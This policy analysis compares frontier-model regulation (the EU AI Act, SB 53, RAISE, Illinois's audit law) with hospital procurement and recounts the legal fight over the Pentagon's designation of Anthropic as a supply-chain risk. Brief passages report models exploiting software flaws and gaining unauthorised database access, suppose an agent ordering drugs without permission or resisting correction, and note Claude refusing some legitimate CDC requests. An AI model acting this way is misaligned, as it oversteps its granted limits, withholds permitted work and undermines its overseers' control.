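The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this means any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the model's systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed sets out how to do this. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide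 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Lawmakers then dropped its most disputed parts, including a duty to build in a full shutdown mechanism, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* calls the newer bill "very light-touch".

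New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other American jurisdiction requires one. Legislators in California and New York also considered mandatory outside checks but removed them before their bills became law.

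Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In spring 2026 the White House considered a formal review before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The order the White House issued in June only created a voluntary framework.

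Congress has not passed a frontier-model law or overridden the states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 order instead threatens to withhold federal funds from states with rules the administration considers onerous. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license independent bodies to audit large developers, but would block state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

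| Source of the duty | Evidence the developer produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model tests, systemic-risk assessment, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, report on each new model, incident reports | State officials; outside evaluation is optional |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | A state oversight office |
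| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar documents and an audit | An independent auditor and the state |
| CAISI agreements | Access to the model before release | Government testers |
| Company frameworks | Whatever the company has promised | The company and anyone it invites |

### How the two approaches differ

| | Hospital procurement | Frontier-model oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision to buy or renew | The model's training computation or the developer's size, then a release or an incident |
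| Whose harm it covers | The hospital's patients and staff | The public, mainly in large disasters |
| What is tested | The finished product, ideally in the hospital's workflow | The underlying model's dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| Who verifies | Hospital staff, sometimes a shared testing service | Regulators, government testers or auditors |
| Penalty | A lost sale, a withheld fee or the end of the contract | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of turnover in the EU for larger companies |
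| How fast it adapts | A hospital can change its questions in weeks, but contracts last for years | Laws take a year or more; companies can revise their frameworks at any time |

A lost sale can hurt a small vendor more than a fine hurts a large developer. The vendor in the earlier worked example earned at most $1.5 million a year from all its hospitals. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Repeated violations could cost more, and bad publicity may matter more than the fines.

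Legislation is slow even when it succeeds. About 15 months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring companies to publish their methods without prescribing the tests. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends required transparency as the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A hospital can react sooner by adding a question about a newly discovered scribe error to its next purchase, although it may have to wait for renewal to ask its current vendor.

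### Could purchasers do the regulator's work?

The argument that purchasers could replace a regulator has four premises:

1. Buyers bear the harm that an unsafe product causes.
2. Buyers can verify the evidence.
3. Buyers can refuse to buy.
4. Buyers ask about the risks that matter.

If all four conditions held, developers would have to satisfy customers at least as demanding as a regulator. All four hold partly for a sepsis alert, but much less for the model underlying an AI scribe.

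A hospital should have a stronger motive than a regulator to look for faults in an AI tool, because the hospital's staff deal with the consequences and the regulator's staff do not. If a sepsis alert misses a case, the hospital has to treat the patient and may have to pay compensation. Its nurses also have to deal with the false alarms.

But the patient bears most of the harm. If nobody realises that a better alert would have caught the sepsis, the hospital pays nothing extra. Contracts can also shift losses between the hospital and the vendor without compensating the patient. A defender of the premise could reply that hospitals do not act only to save money, since clinicians have professional duties and nondiscrimination law applies whether or not anyone sues. That reply is strong for harms staff can see, but weak for a fault that only a comparison between groups would reveal, such as an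 alert that misses more cases in patients over 80.

**Buyers can verify the evidence.** A hospital has the patients, the records and the staff who respond to alerts, so it can learn things that a model company cannot easily discover. Even Ontario's small test found errors in every approved AI scribe.

Many hospitals lack the cases or the experts to test an AI product well. Almost none could test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, because that requires specialists in dangerous pathogens and sometimes secret information. Testers may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, which a company has good reason not to give to every customer.

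A hospital could rely on someone else's check, for instance by asking its vendor whether the model's developer has had an Illinois audit. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the hospital would only be confirming that an audit required by law and carried out by an auditor had taken place.

Hospitals can refuse to buy an AI scribe and easily switch to another vendor, so scribe vendors have to take their demands seriously. Hospitals have less influence over the company that supplies the underlying model, because they pay it only through the vendor. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a scribe, and the vendor passes 5% of that, or $7,500, to the model company. If 1,000 such hospitals cancelled, the model company would lose $7.5 million a year, which is 1.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million.

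Vendors could apply more pressure, because each one combines the demand of many hospitals and may be able to switch models. This works if vendors care about the same evidence as their customers. A vendor that must win sales on note quality, speed and price will probably choose its model for those qualities. Every model good enough for its scribe may also raise the same concerns, and a vendor that refused them all would have no product to sell.

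**Buyers ask about the risks that matter to them.** Hospitals ask about false alarms, patient groups and workflow, none of which SB 53 covers. They also care about cyberattacks because an attack can close an emergency department, and every American frontier bill in the CSIS comparison covers that risk.

Hospitals can prevent only some cyberattacks through purchasing. A hospital can make the vendor of its AI scribe secure the product, but it cannot stop criminals from using the same model through another account to attack the hospital. Refusing to buy the scribe would not stop them either. Hospitals could demand safer models together, but they would have to want the testing enough to pay for it, and they usually won't for harms outside the hospital.

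### Harm outside the hospital

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes models that have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Most of the people such behaviour could harm are not patients of any particular hospital.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a $1 million testing programme would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose also that the country's 5,000 hospitals would together bear 2% of the damage.

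| Who considers paying for the test | Their share of the damage | Expected saving | Worth $1 million to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | $4,000 | $20 | No |
| All hospitals together | $20 million | $100,000 | No |
| Everyone affected | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |

The important difference is in the second row. Hospitals could get a validation study by agreeing on one, but with frontier models they could all agree and still have no financial reason to pay, since 98% of the damage would fall on other people.

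Loss of control over AI, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's instructions and resists correction, creates an extreme form of the same problem. But a smaller loss of control does concern hospitals. An AI agent with access to patients' records could order a drug without permission, so a hospital has good reason to test before buying whether the agent stays within its limits. That test might reveal something useful about the underlying model, but it would not show what the model could do with other tools or for a user who wanted it to cause harm.

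A national health service has broader interests than a single hospital, because the government that pays for it also has to deal with disasters outside the health service. The service could include questions about dangerous capabilities in its contracts. But a government can legally require every frontier developer to answer them, including companies that sell nothing to hospitals.

### Checkbox compliance in frontier oversight

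Frontier-model laws are also open to checkbox compliance. SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer, and California can fine the developer for breaking that framework, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider biological risks before release". A promise not to release a model that gets novices past a stated point in a laboratory task is worth far more to the public, but a company can easily break it.

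Outside checks are weak in places too. SB 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator, so a company can comply by reporting that it did not, much as record vendors could under ONC's rule. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois is harder to satisfy with a brief disclosure, but an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without establishing that the framework was strict enough. An auditor could also be lenient to keep the company's business.

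Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing the safeguards and government verifying their claims. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, provided the state hires people who can verify those claims. Several contributors have close ties to the industry. Since finishing their work on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

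Even strict enforcement of SB 53 would miss most of what can go wrong in a ward. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons or evading control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a popular AI scribe writes 100 million notes a year and one in a million leads to a serious injury. The resulting 100 injuries would be twice the law's threshold, but they would happen one at a time in different clinics and involve no weapon or escaped model, so the developer could comply fully with SB 53 without counting them.

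The European rules cover more, including large-scale manipulation and some risks to fundamental rights, but the model company still evaluates its model, not the scribe that uses it. A wrong setting in the vendor's software, or a doctor who has stopped reading drafts, would not appear in the company's report. For evidence of such problems, hospitals depend on device rules or, where those don't apply, on their own questions.

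### What the federal government requires as a buyer

The United States government is a much larger buyer than any hospital and can back its demands with law. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Agencies must stop using AI that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver. High-impact AI includes AI for diagnosis and treatment, so the requirements apply to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

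The agency has the duty to test. A vendor has to help only as far as its contract requires, although an agency that cannot finish its tests has a good reason to choose another vendor. In December 2025 OMB also told agencies buying language models to obtain documents including an acceptable-use policy and a model card or something similar. That guidance implements a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so protecting patients is not its main purpose.

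Defence has the most demanding checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a clearance for secret work. Before the military uses a new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and its answers to realistic prompts. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Few hospitals could get every new version of an AI scribe tested this way.

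A government buyer can also get a product changed by complaining. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to adapt Claude to its work. That change concerned usefulness, but a hospital with the same influence could ask for a safety fix.

### Why the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk

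A powerful buyer can also demand fewer limits on a product. By July 2025 Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Based on its training and testing of Claude, Anthropic argued that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

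In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, or the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's alert *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), it was the first such designation of an American company.

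An internal memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons:

- Anthropic's terms would restrict the military beyond what the law requires.
- Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation, and the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.
- Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to the limits.
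- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation.
- Anthropic had been increasingly hostile in the press during the negotiations.

A hospital would recognize the concern about reliability, because it also needs to know whether a vendor can switch off a product that staff depend on. The government also had a serious argument that officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use that one of its executives had questioned.

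Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
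| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the government acted | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The California court stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. It objected to the wider punishment, which it found had no real basis in a fear of sabotage. By then the government had retreated from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The court also noted that the government had not explained in the record why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases or changes in a model. In March, a day after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei that the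 two sides were "very close".

The appeals court took a broader view of risk. Under the 2018 law, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on the definition of a risk, but they are much harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted.

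Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

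### What the dispute reveals about a buyer's power

The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop the two limits, even though Anthropic risked losing a contract of up to $200 million and other business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A hospital is unlikely to change a model company's policy by threatening to cancel its contract for an AI scribe. But the Pentagon could buy from competitors, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. A buyer can therefore change which products it gets without changing what any one developer does.

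The consequences also spread beyond the military. The VA suspended access to Claude, and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version. Both were following the president's order, which was unrelated to whether Claude was safe for health work. An agency that depends on one model can therefore lose it suddenly for reasons that don't concern its patients.

Mayer Brown reports that by July the ban had led agencies, and even offices within one agency, to ask contractors to certify in materially different ways that they did not use Anthropic's products. Contractors had to work out what each form meant, much as AI vendors do with hospitals' questionnaires. A signed certificate records a company's statement that it avoids one supplier, but includes no test of the model the company uses instead.

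A hospital could make a smaller version of the Pentagon's demand by insisting on a scribe "for all clinical uses". A vendor that has found its scribe works poorly in psychiatry would lose the sale by answering honestly, while a competitor that never tested its scribe there could readily sign. It would be safer for the hospital to ask the vendor to list the uses it does not support, with the results behind each limit, and to score a well-supported limit in the vendor's favour.
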